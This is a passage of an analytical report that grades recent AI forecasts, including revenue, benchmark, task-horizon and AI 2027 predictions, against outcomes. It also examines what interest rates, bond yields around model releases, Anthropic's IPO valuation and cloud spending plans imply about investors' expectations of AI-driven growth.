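The forecast was too low partly because it used an out-of-date starting value, which accounts for a factor of 1.36. It also underestimated growth by a factor of 1.40, since revenue grew 4.75× from the correct starting value and the forecast implied 3.4× from the outdated one. The two contribute about equally to the error. Correcting the starting value alone would not have been enough, because many respondents wrote that they expected growth of 2–3× a year, which would give at most $19 billion from the correct value.

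Skilled forecasters made the same mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic expected to earn

In mid-2025 The Information described projections that Anthropic and OpenAI had made about six months earlier. Anthropic projected 2025 revenue of $2 billion in its base case and $4 billion in its optimistic case. Its actual revenue was nearly $4.6 billion. OpenAI projected $13 billion. Its run rate rose from $5.5 billion to $13 billion by August and about $20 billion at the end of the year. If growth between those dates was smooth, its revenue was roughly $12 billion, close to its projection.

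Both companies then expected growth to slow in 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025) reports that Anthropic was targeting a run rate of $20 billion by the end of 2026 in its base case and $26 billion in its best case. These targets implied growth of 2.2–2.9×, down from 9× in 2025. The run rate had passed $19 billion by early March, according to Bloomberg, and reached $81 billion by the end of October, four times the base case. Epoch AI cites a later upper estimate from Anthropic of 4× growth, which was still less than half of the actual growth.

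OpenAI was right to expect slower growth. It reportedly budgeted for growth of 2.2×, and its run rate grew about 2.4× between the end of 2025 and the end of November 2026. If the budget referred to full-year revenue, the forecast was too low by a wider margin, because the run rates imply that annual revenue will roughly triple.

By autumn OpenAI's expectations were too high. In October the company gave investors a target for annualized revenue, which Rao (2026), in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*, describes as an attempt to reassure them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November. It had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below internal expectations, which implies that OpenAI had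 expected a little over $60 billion. Epoch AI's trend line for OpenAI, which was nearly right in August, would also have reached about $60 billion by the end of November. According to the report, the poor reception of GPT-6.2 caused at least part of the shortfall.

Some of Anthropic's unexpected gain may be OpenAI's loss, but that cannot explain all of it. Anthropic's base case and OpenAI's budget for the end of 2026 add up to about $66 billion, half the latest combined run rate of $131 billion.

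Longer-range projections were too low as well. OpenAI's and Anthropic's optimistic revenue projections for 2027, made around the start of 2025, totalled $85 billion, and the two companies will probably earn about that much in 2026. Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and would add about $20 billion by the end of the year at October's pace, while OpenAI's run rates imply roughly $35 billion for the year.

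### How AI 2027's authors graded it

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, included numerical predictions for interim progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked 15 of these in February 2026. For each, they estimated a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario, so 0.5 means half as fast. For example, in the scenario the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so it rose by about a fifth as many percentage points as predicted.

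| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue | About $20 billion, against $18 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion by October 2025 instead of June, a pace of 0.44 |
| Task horizon at 80% success | 1.04 times the pace of the intended forecast, 0.66 times the pace of the published graph, which had an error |
| Compute | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
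| AI's speed-up of AI research | A pace of 0.17 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the multipliers within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58–66% depending on the method, and summarized the result as roughly 65%. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave compute less weight because they were more uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of it. This is reasonable, but it lowered the result by 10 points or more.

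The 0.17 for research speed-up is also easy to misread. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, the forecasters explain that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. By the end of 2025, the real speed-up had only reached about the level they had assumed for the start. Progress measured from that assumed level was therefore very slow, although the speed-up had grown about as fast as they expected.

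A note added in July 2026 gave a figure of about 75%, based on newer data. The August update by Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 compute predictions, so the rise from 65% reflects a change in what they graded as well as new data. Revenue had also moved well ahead of the scenario, which had the leading company at $55 billion in 2026.

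They convert a pace into dates by stretching the scenario's calendar. AI 2027 depicts AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after April 2025. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Dividing by 0.75 gives August 2027 to December 2028. Both ranges assume that the ratio stays constant, which events in 2026 gave good reason to doubt.

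### Forecasts that missed the 2026 acceleration

The slower pace of 2025 made some forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, more cautious just before progress sped up. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027, was the most conservative of the group. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moves its date for an AI that outperforms the best programmers slightly earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

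Ryan Greenblatt, the AI researcher whose model Tadepalli used, had expected AI progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR estimated about 2 for Anthropic, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The gap between Greenblatt's forecast and METR's estimate is probably real, but its size is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true value were 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. If Greenblatt meant only the acceleration due to AI, his forecast should be compared with about 1.8 using METR's attribution, or less than 1.5 using Tadepalli's. The AI Futures Project's model also did not predict the acceleration.

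Cotra's January guess of a 24-hour task horizon by the end of 2026 looked too low within two months. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra also scored ten predictions about specific tasks as of mid-August. Cotra had given AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. AI had clearly or probably done three of the easier tasks: playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old, making a simple visual novel, and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably done one of the harder tasks, producing mathematics worthy of a top journal, but it had not planned a wedding or made a festival-quality short film.

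Cotra concludes that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted, but the probabilities still look accurate. They imply that AI would do about four of the first group and one of the second by the end of December, which is close to what it was on track to do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's continuing panel made a more cautious forecast, even though the acceleration was already under way. From April 20 to May 11, 2026, it asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% task horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, when the record was 1.5 hours. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between the start of the survey and the end of the year would require a doubling time of about seven months, the same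 as METR's original trend. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. It may already have reached eight hours. If the 40-hour horizon on METR's new tasks is at 50% success, and the 80% horizon is 4 to 6 times shorter, as it was on the old tasks, then the 80% horizon is now about 7 to 10 hours.

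The panel's longest-range forecasts are far from being tested. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AI can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. If this happens, the median forecast date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Members who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their estimates of the impact AI will have by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much as experts did.

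### The errors by quantity and forecaster

| Who forecast | When | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 9.7% average chance of four AI results | All four happened | Too low |
| Experts | 2022 | 24.6% average chance of the same results | All four happened | Too low |
| Experts | 2022 | 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide captured in 2024 | 0.01 million | 60× too high |
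| AI 2025 survey | Winter 2024–25 | $16 billion combined revenue at end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | 1.9× too low |
| AI 2025 survey | Winter 2024–25 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified | 81% | Too high |
| AI 2025 survey | Winter 2024–25 | 62% on Cybench | 82% | Too low |
| Anthropic | Around start of 2025 | $2 billion revenue in 2025, base case | $4.6 billion | 2.3× too low |
| OpenAI | Around start of 2025 | $13 billion revenue in 2025 | About $12 billion, estimated | About right |
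| AI 2027 | April 2025 | $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Growth in compute during 2025 | Mostly on pace | About right |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | $20 billion run rate at end of 2026, base case | $81 billion by October | 4× too low |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24-hour horizon at end of 2026 | About 40 hours, on new tasks | Too low |
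| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | 3.4-hour horizon at 80% success | 3.1 hours by May | Very probably too low |
| Greenblatt | For 2026 | Progress 1.15–1.3 times as fast | About 2 times | Probably too low |
| OpenAI | For late 2026 | Run rate a little above $60 billion | About $50 billion | 1.2× too high |

The size and direction of the errors depend on the quantity being forecast. Most revenue forecasts were too low, and a small error in the starting point cannot explain the gap. Benchmark forecasts for 2025 had no consistent bias, partly because scores cannot exceed 100%, which limits the possible error.

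Few forecasts of compute growth have been scored. One older case suggests that compute growth was easier to predict than growth in how efficiently developers use it. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, forecasts by Cotra and Tom Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing each dollar would buy. But they predicted that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual rate was 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

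The type of forecaster made less difference. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of the project's staff in 10th, 16th and 41st place out of 413. They scored worst on benchmarks where they had predicted too much progress. Superforecasters were more sceptical of AI than experts in 2022, but by 2026 they expected an eight-hour horizon two years sooner. Anthropic made the largest revenue error in the table despite having the best data on its own sales, though a company has reasons to choose a base case it can beat.

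### How much the record can show

The table has 16 rows but contains far fewer independent tests. When a group of n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they say as much about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for these forecasts, but it must be high for revenue, since the surge in demand for Anthropic's models raised almost every total.

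The choice of questions also affects forecasters' scores. People write surveys about quantities that are already changing quickly, so a technology that stalls early rarely gets a question. Cotra notes that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI. These choices favor forecasters who expect fast progress, while lists full of dramatic events favor those who expect little change. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among 59 of its predictions from 2018 to 2024, but most were for unlikely events, such as a particular company deal collapsing. Someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would also have scored well, without knowing anything about growth.

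Most of the AI forecasts in the table also cover less than two years, all during a boom. They can show that forecasters expected revenue growth to slow sooner than it did, but they give almost no evidence of how well anyone would predict the end of the boom. The nearest case is OpenAI's flat revenue this autumn, which has lasted two months. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030.

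## What market prices and investment plans imply

Investors have more to lose from a wrong forecast than people who answer surveys do, and the prices they pay depend on what they expect to happen years from now. Economists can work backward from bond yields, share prices and companies' investment plans to the growth that would justify them. Long-term interest rates fit an economy growing at its usual pace, but the largest technology companies are investing as if AI were about to become far more productive.

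### Real interest rates and expected growth

A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. Borrowers have to offer them a higher rate to make them lend. The simplest version of this idea is

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate and g is the expected yearly growth of consumption. Impatience, ρ, is how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later. Sensitivity to growth, θ, sets how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to that person.

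*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses a ρ of 1% and a θ of 1 for a rough calculation. The result depends heavily on θ, for which the paper cites a range equivalent to 0.5 to 5.

| θ | Real rate if growth is 2% | Real rate if growth is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 16% |
| 1 | 3% | 31% |
| 2 | 5% | 61% |

Their threshold for transformative AI that goes well is growth of 30% a year. They also consider AI that causes human extinction. The risk of extinction raises interest rates too, because people have little reason to save for a future they may not live to see. In the formula, this risk acts like extra impatience, so a 5% yearly risk of extinction adds about 5 percentage points to the rate. Share prices are harder to interpret, because fast growth might raise future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount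 them, and extinction would make shares worthless.

Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on March 31, Halperin puts the 30-year US real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. With a ρ of 1% and a θ of 1, that rate implies ordinary growth of 1.75% a year.

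Yields have stayed high since. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, puts government bond yields near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. These yields include expected inflation, so they can't be compared directly with Halperin's figure. The Bank attributes the rise in UK yields mainly to higher energy prices and resilient growth, though it thinks AI investment may also be pushing up real rates around the world.

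A rate of 2.75% is strong evidence against a market that is confident of explosive growth, but weak evidence against one that thinks it possible. Suppose growth will be 2% a year for the next 30 years, except for a chance p that it jumps to 30% after ten years. With the same ρ and θ, the price today of a bond that pays $1 in 30 years is

(1 − p) × e^(−0.9) + p × e^(−6.5)

The second term is tiny because people would be so rich in that case that they would hardly value the extra dollar. The price determines the yield.

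| Chance of explosive growth | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A 10% chance of an economic upheaval greater than the Industrial Revolution therefore adds only a third of a percentage point, far too little to distinguish from the effects of energy prices or government borrowing. Halperin concludes only that markets do not expect 30% growth soon "with any strong degree of confidence", and that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expect 5%.

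### Why rates might stay low anyway

The theory has some support in ordinary times. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and long-range surveys from 89 countries to show that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. But none of these data come from an economy growing at close to 30% a year, so applying the relationship to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the evidence.

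Uncertainty is one reason the relationship might fail. People save more when the future is riskier, which pushes rates down. If v is the variance of growth, the formula becomes

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²v

With a θ of 2, one extra point of expected growth raises the rate by two points, and uncertainty with a standard deviation of 10 points cancels that increase. Cancelling the effect of a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would take a standard deviation of about 53 points. Uncertainty could therefore easily offset the effect of a moderate acceleration on the rate, but it would have to be enormous to offset the effect of an explosive one.

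New products could also weaken the link. If AI makes it possible to buy treatments that do not exist today, an extra dollar may remain valuable to people who are already rich, so they would keep saving. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". This objection applies only to the optimistic scenario, since the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

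Other models predict large increases in interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) finds that competition to be wealthy when transformative AI arrives would push one-year rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. Because the models disagree this much, the level of interest rates is better evidence against the most dramatic short-term forecasts than for any particular arrival date.

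### Bond yields around model releases

A more direct test is how bond yields move when investors get news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

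Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, to see how often chance alone would produce such a fall. The result was significant over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, even after they corrected for testing many bonds at once (p = 0.039), but not over 30 days on either side (p = 0.13).

They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Its users' median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier after 17 releases and later after 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases that moved the forecast earlier. Under the simple formula, yields should have risen around those releases, because good news about AI should raise expected growth and interest rates with it.

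Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to it. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) took an earlier version of the study to mean that markets do not believe in it. In the simplest model, each release would have lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, expected annual growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, which is most of the normal growth rate in rich countries. Andrews and Farboodi call these estimates surprisingly large and discuss other explanations.

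AI could lower bond yields even if it makes the economy grow faster. It may shift income toward people who own shares, and if the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out, they will save more and push yields down. Yields could also fall if the gains go to wealthy households that save most of what they receive. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) give a third explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Tax revenue rises with growth much more than government spending does, so good news about AI makes US government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

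*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of models that only their developer can run, but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors may expect downloadable models to spread the gains more widely, though other differences between the releases could also explain the result.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. If each of the 30 releases had permanently lowered yields by a tenth of a point, the total decline would be three points. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) adds up the changes in four estimates of the long-run real rate over three-day windows around AI news. Across those windows, the estimates fell by a total of only 0.23 to 0.35 points in the first half of the 2020s, while the long-run rate rose by about one point over roughly the same period. AI news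 therefore does not explain the rise, at least not through sudden reactions to new models.

Investors could also have learned about AI gradually, from spending plans and company results. A Reuters columnist suggested in spring 2026 that long-term bond markets might finally be adjusting to the latest increases in AI spending. A study of three-day windows would miss a change like that.

### The growth implied by Anthropic's listing price

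On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest stock market listing ever. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion. That is more than 18 times its October revenue run rate of $81 billion, so buyers were paying mostly for expected growth.

To estimate how much growth, suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, Anthropic pays no dividends, and they plan to sell after five years. By then the company keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, and its shares cost 25 times its yearly profit, which is a price for a company that is still growing well. The revenue it needs is

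V × (1 + k)^T / (m × M)

where V is today's value, k the required return, T the number of years, m the profit margin and M the multiple of profit. This gives 1.5 × 1.1^5 / (0.25 × 25) trillion dollars, or $387 billion. Starting from $81 billion, revenue has to grow 1.37× a year. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Revenue needed in late 2031 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
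| None | $387 billion | 1.37× |
| Profit margin of 10% | $966 billion | 1.64× |
| Shares cost 15 times profit | $644 billion | 1.51× |
| Required return of 15% | $483 billion | 1.43× |
| Even chance that the shares become worthless | $773 billion if they do not | 1.57× |
| Value of $1.1 trillion at listing | $283 billion | 1.28× |

The last row reflects a disagreement between sources over the number of shares. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives a value of $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, which implies about 18 billion shares. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) implies about 13 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that staff and investors have a right to receive later. The calculation assumes Anthropic issues no more shares. If the share count rose 3% a year, revenue would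 have to grow about 1.41× a year instead of 1.37×.

All these growth factors are far below Anthropic's recent pace, with its run rate rising ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. If revenue tripled in the first year after the listing, growth of only 12% a year would be enough for the following four years. Investors were clearly not assuming that the recent pace would continue. They may have expected growth to slow sharply, competition to keep profits low, or a fair chance that the company would fail. The price combines all of these, so it cannot show which one they believed.

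The required revenue can also change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion and, on the same assumptions, required revenue of $518 billion in 2031. By the close, the required revenue had fallen to $451 billion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, notes that US share indexes reached seven-month lows that day, so the fall may have reflected the wider market as much as anything about Anthropic.

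Share prices react less to new models than bond yields do. Andrews and Farboodi repeated their test on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and on the chip maker Nvidia. Around model releases, both mostly moved as they did around random dates. Investors may have learned about the models in advance, or the effects of higher profits and higher risk may have cancelled out.

### The cloud companies' spending plans

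Companies that build data centers have to forecast demand several years ahead. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) collected figures on capital spending (buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets) by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Together the five spent about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. At the time of the study, they planned to spend $755 billion in 2026.

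By October, Fortune was reporting new plans for the four largest spenders. Amazon's was clearly higher than before.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, earlier plan | 2026, October plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $83 billion | $132 billion | $200 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $53 billion | $91 billion | $180 billion | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $44 billion | $65 billion | $175 billion | about $170 billion |
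| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $135 billion | up to $145 billion |
| Total | $219 billion | $360 billion | $690 billion | up to $740 billion |

The total rose by at most 7%, and part of that rise comes from comparing the middle of a company's range with the top of it. Microsoft's earlier figure was the middle of a range that stock analysts had put together from its disclosures, not a company plan, so the slight fall in its figure may reflect a difference in method.

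Microsoft's accounting year also ends in June, which makes the 2025 total too low for a calendar-year comparison. The four companies' capital spending in 2025 was about $410 billion, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The October plans therefore imply that 2026 spending will be up to 1.8 times the 2025 level, rather than double.

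Wachter and Wachter use the spending to estimate what the companies believe about AI's productivity. A company keeps adding data centers until the next one would only just cover its cost, so it builds more if AI becomes more productive. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the amount of capital companies want rises in proportion to productivity. They calculate that the investment projected through 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of about 2.7.

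That increase alone would add 5 percentage points to US economic output by 2030. If more jumps of the same size follow, the total could reach 58 points. Even 5 points is much more than some economists expect. Wachter and Wachter cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

In their model, expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, but the rate on safe bonds rises by only half a percentage point because the growth is so uncertain. The simple formula with a θ of 1 would have added about five points. The spending plans may therefore be more compatible with the bond market's ordinary interest rates than they seem.

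The estimate measures what the companies believe, and they could be wrong. Each may also be investing to take customers from the others, in which case spending that makes sense for one company could be too much for all of them together. Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with the investment.

### Borrowing and the case for overvaluation

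The Bank of England's November warning mostly concerned how companies pay for this investment. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

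The Bank of England thinks share prices are still high on some measures, even after large recent falls, and depend heavily on technology companies earning the AI profits that investors expect, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's report on the Bank's warning (2026). Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had raised a similar concern earlier in the month. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) describes the danger that markets overvalue the returns or that profits arrive late.

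Late profits matter because loan payments are due whether or not customers have arrived. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6% for a data center whose chips will be obsolete in five years. The company needs to earn about $2.4 billion a year to repay the loan in that time. If customers arrive a year late, it needs about $3.1 billion in each of the remaining four years, or 29% more. A one-year error in forecasting when demand will arrive could therefore ruin the borrower, even if the forecast amount is correct.

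A company's shares can also be too expensive even if it grows quickly. If Anthropic's revenue grew 25% a year, it would triple to $247 billion by late 2031. On the earlier assumptions about profit, the company would then be worth about $1.5 trillion, and investors who bought at the listing price would have earned less than 1% a year. Past research gives some reason to worry about this, since analysts have tended to be too optimistic about fast-growing companies.

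None of this shows that prices are too high now. The Bank's job is to prepare for bad outcomes, so it has good reason to warn about a crash even if it is unlikely. Even when prices are right on average, an outcome that investors correctly judged improbable can damage a financial system with heavy debts. The Bank also credits AI investment with supporting global growth.

### When a later price rise shows an earlier mistake

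A share can rise tenfold even if the market valued the company correctly, though people often take such a rise as proof that the market underestimated it. Suppose a young company has a 10% chance of being worth $100 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring interest, a fair price today is $10 billion, so the company's value rises tenfold if it succeeds. Hardly anyone writes about the nine in ten such companies that fail.

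A fair test would compare the average return on every AI company that investors could have bought at a certain date, including those that later collapsed, with the return on other investments of similar risk. Counting how many companies beat expectations would be misleading. In this example, even fair prices would turn out to be too high for nine of the ten companies, and the one large success would offset those losses.

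Forecasts offer another test, because people revise them. A good forecast already includes everything known at the time, so nobody should be able to predict whether the next revision will be up or down. Economists can check this with

next revision = a + b × last revision

If forecasters use their information well, both a and b are zero. If b is positive, upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, which means forecasters are adjusting too slowly. If b is negative, they are overreacting and then correcting themselves. If a is positive, forecasts drift upward even without a previous increase. Suppose analysts raised their forecast for a chip maker's revenue by 10% every quarter for two years. After a few quarters, they should have noticed the pattern and made the rest of the adjustment at once.

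The test needs many revisions that do not all share one cause. The four cloud companies' higher plans for 2026 are therefore weak evidence, since all four were responding to the same demand. A higher spending plan is also a decision, and it does not prove that the earlier plan was a mistake, because the company may have learned something it could not have known before.

Bond yields have fallen on good news about AI. If faster growth raises rates and investors kept underestimating how much AI would speed up growth, yields should have risen repeatedly on such news. The fall is only a weak reason to doubt that bond investors are making this error, because it has other possible explanations.

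Anthropic's shares had traded for only about two weeks by early December 2026. They closed their first day 17% above the listing price but 13% below the price at which trading opened.
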